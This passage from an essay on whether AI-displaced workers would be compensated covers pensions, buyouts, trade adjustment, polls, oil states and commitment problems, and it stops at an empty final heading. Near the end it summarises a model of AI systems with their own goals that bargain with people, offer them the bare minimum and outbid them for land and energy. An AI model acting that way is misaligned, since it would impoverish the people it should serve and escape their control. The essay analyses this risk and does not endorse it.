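Real elections fit the model in some respects. Thomas Husted and Lawrence Kenny (1997) found that turnout and welfare spending rose after American states abolished poll taxes and literacy tests, which had kept many poor people from voting. The model also predicts that more unequal countries will redistribute more, but the United States redistributes less than Sweden even though its incomes before tax are more unequal. The top American federal income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 37% today, while the richest people's share of income rose.

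Political scientists have several explanations for why democracies don't redistribute more. Poor people vote less often, so the median voter is richer than the median earner. Some people with low incomes expect to be rich later. Voters also choose between parties that disagree about immigration, abortion and other issues, so a driver who would gain from a higher tax may vote for the party that opposes it.

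### Why retired people do well

Public pensions are the best evidence that a democracy will support people who no longer work. They averaged 8.8% of GDP in 2023–24 across 32 OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, according to the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. Greece and Italy spend around 16%, according to Lusa's *State in top 6 with spending on pensions related to GDP* (2025). OECD figures that use a slightly different measure and leave out the United States and several other countries put pensions at about 21% of government spending.

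Pensioners vote in large numbers, but that may not explain how much governments spend on pensions. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) found that democracies spend no more on pensions than non-democracies with similar incomes and populations. Germany introduced its state pension in 1889, when its government answered to the emperor and its chancellor wanted to draw workers away from socialism.

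Pensioners also argue that they paid for their pensions, which is powerful in politics even though early recipients had paid very little. Ida May Fuller, the first American to receive a monthly Social Security cheque, had paid in $24.75 and collected almost $23,000.

The third explanation is that everyone expects to grow old. A 30-year-old who votes to protect pensions is protecting her own future income, and in the meantime she may not have to support her parents. This explanation matters most for the assessor. Nurses and drivers have the same reason to vote for her benefit if they expect AI to replace them too, but not if they think only office workers are at risk.

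Even pensioners may each get less as their numbers grow. OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) reports 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and projects 52 by 2050. Pension spending, however, should reach only 10.0% of GDP. Dividing spending by the ratio of older to working-age people, spending per older person would fall from about 27% of GDP per working-age person to about 19%. The spending and population figures don't cover exactly the same countries, and part of the fall would come from people retiring later. Still, the fall suggests that a larger group of voters doesn't necessarily get more per head.

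### Buying out coal workers and tobacco growers

Some workers have also negotiated good terms. In 2018 the German government set up a commission to plan the end of coal power, with seats for trade unions, employers, environmental groups and the coal regions. All but one of its 28 voting members backed a deal to close the last plants by 2038. The resulting law lets coal workers aged 58 or over stop work when their mine or power station closes. For up to five years, they receive payments based on the pension they have earned, and the government covers the usual pension reduction for retiring early.

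The government set aside up to €4.8 billion for these payments. The mines and plants employed roughly 25,000 people, so that is at most about €190,000 per worker, although many will be too young to qualify or will retire normally. The government also promised up to €40 billion for the coal regions, or €1.6 million per worker, but that money pays for projects such as railways and research institutes. The two main lignite companies were to get €4.35 billion.

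American tobacco growers made a different bargain, giving up federal price support in return for payments. Since 1938 the government had kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much each holder of a *quota* could sell. By 2004 the system was failing, because high prices drove buyers to cheaper foreign leaf and the government responded by cutting the quotas. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) reports that when Congress abolished the system, quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota, growers received $3, and people who were both received $10. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid the total of $9.6 billion over ten years.

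About 437,000 owners and 57,000 growers qualified, and most of the growers were also owners. Payments averaged $19,400 to $22,000 per person, or around $2,000 a year, but they varied widely. Someone who owned and grew 10,000 pounds received $100,000. Capehart expected prices to fall by 30 to 40%. With leaf selling for a little under $2 a pound, this would cost a grower 60 to 80 cents a pound each year. An owner-grower received $10 a pound, or a dollar a year for ten years, which more than covered the expected fall in price over that period.

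Most of the tobacco quota buyout money went to people who weren't growing tobacco. At least 380,000 quota owners grew none themselves, and many rented their quota to someone who did. Hired field workers, who had neither a quota nor a crop to sell, got nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*, the bills aimed to compensate owners for the lost value of an asset, with separate payments for active growers. The US Department of Agriculture later found that many tobacco farms had stopped producing and that those left were mostly larger.

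### What Americans got after the China shock

The evidence from Chinese imports is much less encouraging. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divides the United States into 722 local labour markets and compares those whose industries competed with Chinese goods, such as furniture and toys, with those whose industries did not. It covers 1990 to 2007, when imports from China grew quickly.

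For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income in an area fell by $549 per working-age adult. Government payments and services rose by $58 per resident. About two-thirds of residents are of working age, so the increase was nearly $90 per working-age adult, or about 16% of the lost wages. Almost a third of the increase was medical care, which people couldn't use to cover other expenses.

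Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, accounted for 23 cents of the $58, while disability insurance accounted for $8.40. Autor and colleagues estimate that about one in ten of the people who lost their jobs went on disability benefits.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed areas exposed to Chinese import competition until 2019. The competition had stopped intensifying in about 2010, but employment and income there were still depressed nine years later. Most of the additional government support came from Social Security and Medicare, the programmes for retired and disabled people, while benefits for the poor hardly increased. The welfare state therefore helped mainly by letting people leave the workforce, and a healthy 48-year-old would have struggled to qualify for those programmes.

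The American Enterprise Institute disputes these estimates, arguing that later studies with better methods tend to find effects of Chinese imports less than half as large. Even if the true wage loss were half as large, the same extra benefits would have replaced about a third of it, far less than a pension replaces.

The five-voter example helps explain why Congress didn't do more. Most Americans kept their jobs and could buy cheaper goods, so the middle voter probably gained from the trade that was closing furniture factories.

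### Trade Adjustment Assistance

On paper, TAA was fairly generous. Workers could keep receiving their weekly unemployment benefit while they retrained, for up to 130 weeks in total. Those aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes these rules and the application process. A group of workers, or their union or employer, had to petition the Department of Labor, which then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.

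The U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance programme served more than 5 million people after 1974, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2025). Whether it helped them is disputed. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation by Mathematica, a research company, and three earlier ones that found no improvement in participants' employment.

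In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2022) got a more favourable result with a better method. Some government investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Using records for 300,000 workers, Hyman could therefore compare people whose cases differed mainly in which investigator handled them. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by $50,000, although the annual gain had faded by the end.

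The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that a typical long-serving worker who loses a job earns about $220,000 less over the rest of her career. In its estimate of what excluded workers missed, the Department of Labor puts average income support at $23,000. Added to the $50,000, that would make up about a third of the loss. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of workers, but a third is a respectable result for the few who got in.

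Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has certified no new workers since July 2022. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed. A member of Congress has since drafted a bill to restore the programme, but in September 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor still could not certify anyone.

Congress usually renewed TAA alongside laws that expanded trade, and in 2015 it did so while giving the president special powers to negotiate trade agreements. Those powers lapsed in 2021, and TAA stopped accepting people a year later. This timing suggests that supporters of trade had agreed to help displaced workers partly because they needed votes for trade deals, and had less reason to keep paying when there was no deal to pass. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) applies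 this history to AI and puts commitment first among its principles for future programmes, ahead of speed.

### How much of the loss each group recovered

At Oldham's relief rates in 1833, a family of five living on one average weaver's 75 pence a week would have received a top-up of 15 to 45 pence. By the same measure, that top-up would have replaced 9% to 27% of the fall in weavers' average weekly pay since 1806.

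| Group | Share of lost income replaced | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver's family on relief in Oldham | 9% to 27% | While the family was destitute |
| Americans in areas exposed to Chinese imports | About 16%, including medical care | While they qualified |
| Workers approved for TAA | About a third, mostly from higher earnings | Faded within ten years |
| Average earner retiring after a full career in a rich democracy | Around 60% of take-home pay | For life |
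| Tobacco growers who owned quota | More than all of the expected fall in price | Ten years |
| German coal workers aged 58 or over | The pension already earned, without the usual reduction | Until normal retirement |

The figure for Chinese imports is an average for everyone in an area, including people who lost little and claimed nothing, whereas the weavers' figure is for a family that was getting relief. Many parishes didn't top up earnings at all. An American on food stamps and Medicaid also lives far better than a weaver on parish relief did. But a modern welfare state, in a country with universal suffrage, did not clearly replace a larger share of the loss than one Lancashire parish did.

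All the well-protected groups could prove their claims from existing records, which showed who owned quota in 2002, who worked at each German coal plant, and how old everyone was. TAA applicants, however, had to prove why they had lost their jobs. That would be even harder for someone displaced by AI, particularly a graduate whom nobody hired.

Good records can't be the whole explanation, though, because American coal companies also knew who worked for them. Employment rates in the American coal regions that Autor and colleagues examined were still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. German coal workers lost their jobs because of a law, and the government wanted their unions' support for it. American miners mostly lost theirs to machines, cheaper fuels and competing mines, none of which required a negotiation. Germany also has a more generous welfare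 state, so the comparison can't show how much the negotiation helped.

Tobacco growers fit the same pattern, since Congress was abolishing a right it had created and the growers' representatives could hold out for payment. Pensioners don't fit it, because nobody needs their consent. Their numbers seem to protect them, as does younger people's expectation of drawing pensions themselves.

The assessor's union, if she has one, might negotiate a settlement before the insurer installs the system, but this would only work while the insurer still needed its staff. Otherwise, she needs enough other voters to believe that they will be displaced next.

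### What voters want in 2026

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. But only 19% felt a great deal of anxiety about its effects on employment and job security, the lowest share for any of the six areas in the question. For privacy, the share was 33%. This suggests that most people don't yet expect to be in the assessor's position.

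The same poll produced the most widely quoted figure on sharing AI wealth. Half the respondents were told that a senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69% of them supported the idea. The other half were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% supported it. With about 850 people in each half, the five-point gap could easily be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when Sanders wasn't named.

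The 69% is best treated as an upper estimate. Only 21% supported the proposal strongly, while 48% supported it somewhat. The question mentioned no costs and offered no "not sure" option, which between 33% and 56% of people chose on other questions in the survey that offered it. Respondents had also just answered questions about AI causing job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which may have made them more willing to support taking half of the companies' stock.

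A separate poll of 1,000 adults that month, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), asked people to tick any policies they wanted from a list of seven. Only 39.9% ticked the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Free retraining got 37.3%, and easier access to unemployment benefits got 36.3%. These are different policies, so the question format doesn't explain all of the drop from 69%. The drop does show that people are much more likely to approve of an idea when a pollster describes it than to pick it from a list.

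Support for a public fund also isn't the same as support for compensating displaced people. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), income from the stock the American government already owns goes to the government with no set purpose. No current rule would direct income from AI stock to people who lost their jobs.

If displacement stays limited, the displaced may also be outvoted. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that more than 9% of the American workforce, around 15 million people, could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition to AI, according to Financial Express. They would suffer badly, but most voters would still have work, so the displaced would be in the same position as the cleaner in the five-voter example.

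### Do workers at risk ask for compensation?

Researchers disagree about whether workers facing automation want more redistribution. Using surveys from 17 European countries, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019) found that people in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, favoured redistribution more than others did. The link was stronger among people with higher incomes, who had more to lose. This suggests that well-paid people will support a safety net once they feel at risk.

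But people in routine jobs may differ from others in ways that a survey misses. Baobao Zhang tested the idea with an experiment in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). She gave some Americans information about the threat of automation, and their policy preferences barely differed from those of people who hadn't seen it. Reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job, so this is only moderate evidence about how people would vote during mass displacement.

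Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers in Spain and found little sign that those at risk, or those worried about technology, wanted more compensation. The worried workers were more likely to want the government to slow technological change. Most of the weavers hadn't petitioned for compensation either. In Verasight's list of seven policies, 17.7% of Americans selected a ban on using AI. An assessor with these views would vote for a party that promised to keep AI out of her office. If her office adopted it anyway, there might be no party that had campaigned to protect her income.

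## Check whether votes keep their force when work is no longer needed

The five-voter example assumed that the tax rate the middle voter chose would take effect. Elections have worked roughly like that in rich democracies for about a century, but governments needed their voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers throughout that time. If the vote gets its force from those needs, it could weaken once machines meet them.

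### How poorer people got the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich men who ran nineteenth-century parliaments feared revolution, so they gave votes to poorer people who would probably tax them. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Luddite riots, the Manchester meeting of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830 had all happened in the previous twenty years or so. His act still left more than 23 million people without a vote. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park, and extended it again in 1884.

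The rich could have offered money instead of the vote, but they would have paid only while they feared a revolt. Suppose workers are organised enough to threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, and the rich pay each of them £10 in those years. That averages £1 a year. With the vote, workers can set taxes every year and collect the £10 every time. If they could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would average £9, and they might accept those instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest labour movement in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy. They issued a correction to the paper in 2018, so the history is safer to rely on than the exact conditions in their model.

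If AI made revolt hopeless, people without the vote would have no way of winning it in this model. But the assessor already has the vote, and the weakest step in applying the theory to her is inferring whether people could lose the vote from how they won it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it back, on the grounds that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. France, which is part of the history they cover, is an exception. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the next year. Those men had barely got used to voting, so the case is only a mild warning for a country where everyone has voted for generations.

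People have also gained the vote without being able to threaten a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing values. They also say it had little effect on how much the rich paid to the poor, which presumably made it easier to accept. If a displaced majority voted itself an income floor costing 17% of GDP, the rich would have a much stronger reason to go against those values.

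### What governments need from citizens

Kulveit and colleagues note that a state needs its people in at least three ways. Their wages and spending provide most of its tax revenue, so it gains from keeping them healthy and educated. Its soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. Its officials interpret orders and sometimes resist them. AI systems could replace people in all three roles, and could also help the police predict protests and break them up early. Some people call the result the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse* that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. On this view, once a government's money comes from AI, it gets no return from spending on people.

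But individual politicians make a government's decisions, and their interests can differ from the treasury's. A finance minister who loses her job when her party loses an election needs votes, whether the budget comes from wages or from AI profits. So if the treasury comes to depend less on citizens, politicians don't necessarily do so too. They would also have to be able to ignore elections, or win them without offering voters much.

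The motive to override voters depends on how much there is to gain. If the economy had grown by 30% a year for a decade, the $20,000 floor would cost about 1% of GDP, and avoiding that expense would hardly be worth risking a constitutional crisis. In the slow-growth scenario, the floor would cost well over ten times that share of GDP.

Having a job may not preserve leverage either. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* imagines that displaced people find work where customers want a human being, such as personal chefs or fitness instructors. They would earn a living, but nothing essential would stop if they all went on strike. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. The assessor has probably always relied on other people's leverage in this way. If so, her vote would lose little force when the insurer replaces her, and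 much more when machines replace lorry drivers, dockers and police. This makes the argument hard to test, as the essay acknowledges, because democracies could look healthy until machines had taken the last vital jobs.

### What oil states show

An oil field can fund a government while employing very few people, so oil states are the closest existing comparison to a state funded by AI. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Oil dependence at the level of Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

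Food and other farm exports had no such effect. Farming needs many workers, so this fits the idea that governments listen to people whose labour they need. But the effect could equally depend on who gets the money, since farm income goes mostly to private sellers and oil income mostly to the state.

Ross also found that countries were more democratic when more of their revenue came from taxes on incomes, profits and sales. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. His measure includes taxes on companies, so a government that taxed AI profits would count as an ordinary taxing state in his data. The comparison with oil works best for a government that owns the AI companies or earns its money by selling AI abroad. A consumption tax would keep the assessor a taxpayer, but it would give her little bargaining power because she would be paying it with money the government had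 given her.

The damage was concentrated in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts this:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

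Researchers dispute whether oil causes any of this. Ross's result comes largely from comparing different countries. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later used data going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no resource curse. Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period up to the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse appeared from about 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken control of the oil money. Ranjit Lall corrected for gaps in the data and sided with Andersen and Ross, but other researchers have found the post-1980 effect fragile.

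The best evidence that oil does matter comes from countries that were running out of it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, and by about 20 points among larger producers. Oil fields decline mostly for geological reasons, so democratisation is unlikely to have caused the decline.

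However, most of this evidence is about dictatorships that survive. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) lists three well-supported harms from oil: more durable authoritarian governments, more corruption of some kinds, and civil war under certain conditions in poorer countries. It does not list the fall of established democracies, which is the outcome the assessor would need to worry about.

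Norway is the most reassuring case. It was a stable democracy with honest officials for more than half a century before it found oil, and it stayed one. But its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay tax. Norway therefore shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while the state still needs their work and taxes, but no country has tested whether they can do so when it doesn't.

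Guyana, a fragile democracy that recently became rich in oil, is a harder test than Norway. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that democracies like Guyana survive by reforming how politicians compete for power, and that safeguards such as sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) may result from that competition. If they are right, setting up a fund for AI profits would not by itself keep voters powerful.

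### Comfort without influence in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services and low taxes but little say in government. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar depended on taxes from merchants, who expected to be consulted in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. The merchants largely gave up their political role but received a share of the new wealth.

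Oil money doesn't always reach ordinary people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed extremely poor.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers share oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. His subjects had no vote, but he had good reason to fear them, much as the German government feared its socialists.

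So the Gulf states show that people can be well provided for without political influence, which supports the optimists. The assessor might do quite well as a citizen of such a state, compared with subsistence or even with her former income. But she would have no say in the amount, and if AI-run police had made revolt impossible, her rulers would have more reason to follow Equatorial Guinea's example than Oman's.

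### Reasons to think votes will last

In the 1990s, Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Ross criticises them for leaving the oil states of the Arabian Peninsula out of their data. Adding those states wouldn't have produced any collapses, since they weren't democracies, but it would have drawn attention to a problem with applying the finding to AI. Almost all the rich democracies in the data had become rich through their people's work, so we can't tell whether it was the wealth that protected democracy or the fact that the wealth depended on so many people.

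A large majority in a legislature could also still act. If enough American voters wanted a particular data centre shut down, two-thirds of each house of Congress could order it over the president's veto, subject to the constitution. But such a majority would be hard to assemble without any rich or powerful supporters, and somebody would still have to carry out the order.

Officials may well go on carrying out such orders from habit. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes this as the most likely way its argument could fail, and compares it to the position of retired people, who remain powerful because the people with jobs and guns don't want chaos. It still describes a democracy that survives by inertia as fragile. Habit is strong today partly because a general who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of people to go along with him, and each of them expects the others to refuse.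 If machines did their jobs, he would only need to control the machines. Whether votes keep their force could then depend less on public opinion than on who can give orders to the AI systems in the army, the police and the tax office, and on whether those systems would refuse illegal orders.

Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens. But he thinks a gradual loss is easier to deal with than a coup, because people will see it happening and understand it better than anyone can now. This is reasonable as long as people notice the problem while their votes can still fix it. He also suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. This might help people notice the problem, but it wouldn't replace the leverage they had when they could withhold their work.

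### What legal rights protect

As in the weavers' time, the law protects what people own much better than how they earn a living. The American constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and most other democracies have a similar rule. These rules don't cover customers lost to a competitor. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court held that they had suffered a loss but no legal wrong. Property owners aren't protected from competition either. In 1837 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners of a toll bridge in Boston after Massachusetts let another company build a second bridge beside it.

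| What the assessor has | What a court will usually protect |
|---|---|
| Wages and pension she has already earned | The full amount, if the employer or fund can pay |
| Shares held through her pension fund | Compensation if the state takes them, but nothing if a better competitor makes them worthless |
| Severance pay | Whatever her contract or a statute gives her |
| Her future salary | Nothing beyond her notice period, if the insurer dismisses her lawfully |
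| Government benefits | What current law says, until the legislature changes it |

Paying into a public scheme for years doesn't necessarily give someone a property right to its benefits. Ephram Nestor had paid Social Security contributions for 19 years when the United States deported him for having once been a Communist. It stopped his pension under a law passed after he joined the scheme, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that he had no property right to the pension.

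Some constitutions go further. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that the state must guarantee everyone in need enough to survive and to take some part in social life. In 2019 it stopped job centres from cutting the basic benefit by more than 30% to punish people who refused work. South Africa's constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, but only within the state's available resources. These rights don't depend on having lost a job or on why it disappeared, so they would also cover the graduate whom nobody hired. But they protect something close to subsistence and would not restore the assessor's $60,000.

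All of these rights also need judges who will apply them and officials who will obey the judges. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems come to write and interpret most law, the law may become too complicated for ordinary people to use without AI.

### Signs that votes are losing force

A country could watch for several changes while it still had ordinary elections:

- **Revenue:** the government gets a growing share of its money from AI companies or state-owned AI, and less from people's wages. Taxes on all companies' profits provided only about 12% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.
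- **Strikes:** ports, power stations and food deliveries keep running when their staff walk out.
- **Orders:** police, soldiers and tax officials no longer have to approve what AI systems do, so there is nobody to refuse.
- **Enforcement:** legislatures pass popular laws that AI companies ignore without being punished.
- **Benefits:** payments stop responding to elections, for instance because every party that takes office makes the same cuts after promising not to.
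- **Eligibility:** governments make it harder for people who live on benefits to vote, as France did in 1850 by requiring three years' residence, which many workers who moved around for jobs couldn't prove.

None of these is conclusive on its own. A strike may fail because the economy has become more resilient, and parties often break promises for ordinary reasons. The share of revenue from wages will probably fall early, because companies can automate offices before anyone can automate an army. At that stage a government would still depend on people to run the ports and staff the police, so voters would still have some leverage to demand rules about who controls the machines.

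## Test whether a promise of later payment would be kept

While a government still needs people to run its ports and staff its police, those people could demand an income for the years after it stops needing them. But they would have only a promise, so they would face the same commitment problem as the assessors whom the insurer offered an income for life. That problem can make both sides poorer, even the one that wants to make the promise.

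### A promise of 80 or a stake worth 60

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and workers and owners get 50 each. Automation would raise next year's output to 300. Workers can still stop it this year, by striking or voting for a ban, so the owners promise them 80 next year if they allow it. Once the machines are running, the workers can no longer stop it, and the owners could pay them only 10.

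| Next year's outcome | Workers get | Owners get | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Automation, owners keep the promise | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Automation, owners break the promise | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Automation, workers already own a fifth | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The owners gain 70 by breaking their promise. Workers who foresee this expect to get 10 if the change goes ahead and 50 if it doesn't, so they block it. The economy loses 200 of output, although both sides would have been better off if the change had gone ahead and the owners had kept their promise.

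If the workers think the owners will pay with probability *p*, they expect 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 when *p* is above about 57%, so they don't need to be certain of payment. If the owners offer 150, the workers need only about 29% confidence, but the owners would then gain 140 by cheating, so the workers have less reason to believe them.

A one-fifth ownership stake solves the problem if the owners hand it over this year and can't take it back. It pays the workers 60, which is less than the promise but more than they get now, and the owners still get almost five times what they would have had without automation. Any stake between one-sixth and five-sixths would leave both sides better off, so the workers might bargain for much more than a fifth while they can still say no. But if the owners could confiscate the stake and leave the workers with 10, the workers should accept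 a fifth only if they are at least 80% sure of keeping it.

This example gives workers a veto they could use only by acting together. If they can't block automation, it goes ahead and they get 10. The economy loses no output, but the workers are worse off than if they could have refused. The example may explain why worried workers in Spain wanted the government to slow technology down more than they wanted compensation. They may have doubted that the compensation would last, although the survey didn't establish this.

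### Why the stronger side can't bind itself

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used the same reasoning to explain why a country might attack a rival that is growing stronger. Suppose two countries dispute land that is worth 10 in total to whoever holds it permanently, including 1 this year. The declining country has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance from next year, and fighting costs it 0.5.

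If the declining country fights now, it can expect 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, the rival might give it this year's whole yield, worth 1. But next year the rival will offer only what the declining country could then get by fighting, which is worth about 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth 1.45, so the declining country attacks. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but the rival can't commit to that split.

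Fearon stresses that the declining country fights because it expects a bad peace. This can happen even when neither country misjudges the other and the declining country doesn't fear an attack. He adds that the rising country can sometimes avoid the war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as the owners do when they hand over a stake.

Powell (2006) argues that this kind of war has the same basic mechanism as two other conflicts that Fearon had treated separately. One is a surprise attack by a country that gains from striking first. The other is a dispute over something that will change who is stronger, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Automation is like the Munich case because workers who agree to it also give up the ability to bargain over what comes next.

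Inside a country, a court could in principle enforce the owners' promise. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why enforcement often fails for the biggest promises. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain their way to an efficient result, whoever starts with the legal rights. But the state enforces contracts, so nobody can force the people who control the state to keep their own promises.

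In his model, a ruler can seize everything that citizens produce openly. They respond by switching to less productive work that he can't tax, which leaves everyone poorer. He could instead give up power in return for a yearly payment, but then the citizens would be in charge and could stop paying him. Similarly, AI owners may refuse to give displaced people a fifth of the capital if they expect voters to take the rest later.

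A laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, broadly supports the theory. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others. The evidence is modest because the players weren't making decisions about the next forty years of their lives.

Two other papers apply the problem to economic change in democracies. Avinash Dixit and John Londregan (1995) asked why governments so often prop up declining industries instead of helping workers leave them. Workers would have more reason to leave if politicians could commit to giving nothing to those who stay. But politicians pay whoever has political influence at the time, so workers can expect support if they stay. The assessor should therefore care less about what a party promises her now than about how much it will need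 people like her in ten years.

Sanjay Jain and Sharun Mukand (2003) studied when voters will believe a promise to compensate the losers from a reform. A majority that gains from the reform can vote the compensation down afterwards, while a majority that loses can vote to receive it. A promise to the assessor is therefore more credible if AI displaces most of the electorate than if it displaces only her profession, provided that the electorate still controls taxation when the payment is due.

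### When cheap support gets paid

Optimists can reply that the example makes the promise too expensive. The workers' 80 is more than a quarter of output, so the owners have much more to gain by breaking it than they would if support cost only 1% of output.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) provides a way to test this reply. It models people bargaining with AI systems that pursue their own goals. Its central idea is the *disagreement point*, which is what each side is left with if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which can be much less than they had before AI. In the example above, the workers' disagreement point falls from 50 to 10 once the machines are running.

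In the model, people get a share *x* of all resources, and AI makes resources *s* times as productive in their hands:

people's welfare = 1 − e^(−*s* × *x*)

Before AI, *s* is 1 and people hold all resources, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. After AI, they reach the same level when *s* × *x* = 1, so the share they need, *x*, is 1/*s*. A 5% share is enough if AI makes resources 20 times as productive, and 1% is enough if it makes them 100 times as productive.

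Now suppose the AI doesn't care about people and no longer depends on them. Mohseni proves that a deal can then keep people better off than they were before only if refusing it would let them cause the AI a loss larger than the share they need. He measures this loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

| Cost people can impose | Is a good deal possible at *s* = 20, when people need 5%? | Is a good deal possible at *s* = 100, when people need 1%? |
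|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | No | No |
| Nothing | No | No |

The low cost of compensation makes a difference only in the second row. People with no leverage get no such deal, however productive the AI becomes, because the AI could use anything they keep.

The damage people can do may also shrink relative to output as AI improves. Suppose they can destroy 3 units of output out of 100. If output grows tenfold and they can still destroy only 3 units, their leverage falls from 3% to 0.3%. Even if *s* has meanwhile risen from 20 to 100, they need 1% of output, which is more than their leverage can now secure. The optimistic case therefore depends on the share of output needed for support falling faster than people's leverage. Mohseni assumes that leverage shrinks rather than deriving this from the model.

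Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get one. Suppose *s* is 20, people can impose a cost of 10%, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their former welfare. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer them only 1.9% of resources, just enough to match that. Another 3.1% would restore their old standard of living. The AI would still prefer that deal to a conflict, but it has no reason to offer the extra 3.1%.

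Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions, including many in which AI still needed people. Without any care for people, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of cases, but bargaining reached one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

The bleakest results depend on the AI wanting what people have. Mohseni accepts that if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them, they could carry on as before. In the two-period example, workers might go on producing 100 with their old tools if the owners left them alone, but they get only 10 because the owners control the land and machinery. An AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials would leave them in a similar position without any conflict, so how people fare depends heavily on who owns those things when wages disappear.

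### If people control the AI

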